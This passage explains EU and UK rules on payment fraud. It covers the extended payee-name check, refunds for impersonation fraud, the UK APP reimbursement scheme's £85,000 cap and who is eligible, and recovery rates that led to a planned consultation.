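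Linklaters' *Payments in 2026* explains that a new EU regulation would extend the check to all bank transfers, and that payment firms may have to cover fraud losses if the check fails. A European Parliament committee approved the text in May 2026, according to MLex's *Revised EU payment services rules formally approved by lawmakers* (2026). PwC Legal says the extended check will start 27 months after the regulation enters into force. The regulation also creates a right to a refund for impersonation fraud. Freshfields describes this as a right for consumers deceived by someone posing as their payment provider, so a company that pays a false supplier wouldn't qualify.

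The UK gives some victims more protection. Banks and other payment firms must reimburse people tricked into making certain payments, up to £85,000, according to TLT's *Reforms to APP fraud regulation*. The scheme covers only individuals, microenterprises (very small businesses) and eligible charities (Frontier Economics, 2026), so a British company the size of the food manufacturer would have no claim under it.

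Victims recovered 97% of the losses covered by the UK's APP fraud reimbursement scheme but only 65% of losses overall, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026). In response to such inconsistent outcomes for consumers, the UK regulator planned a formal consultation on the scheme for December 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026).
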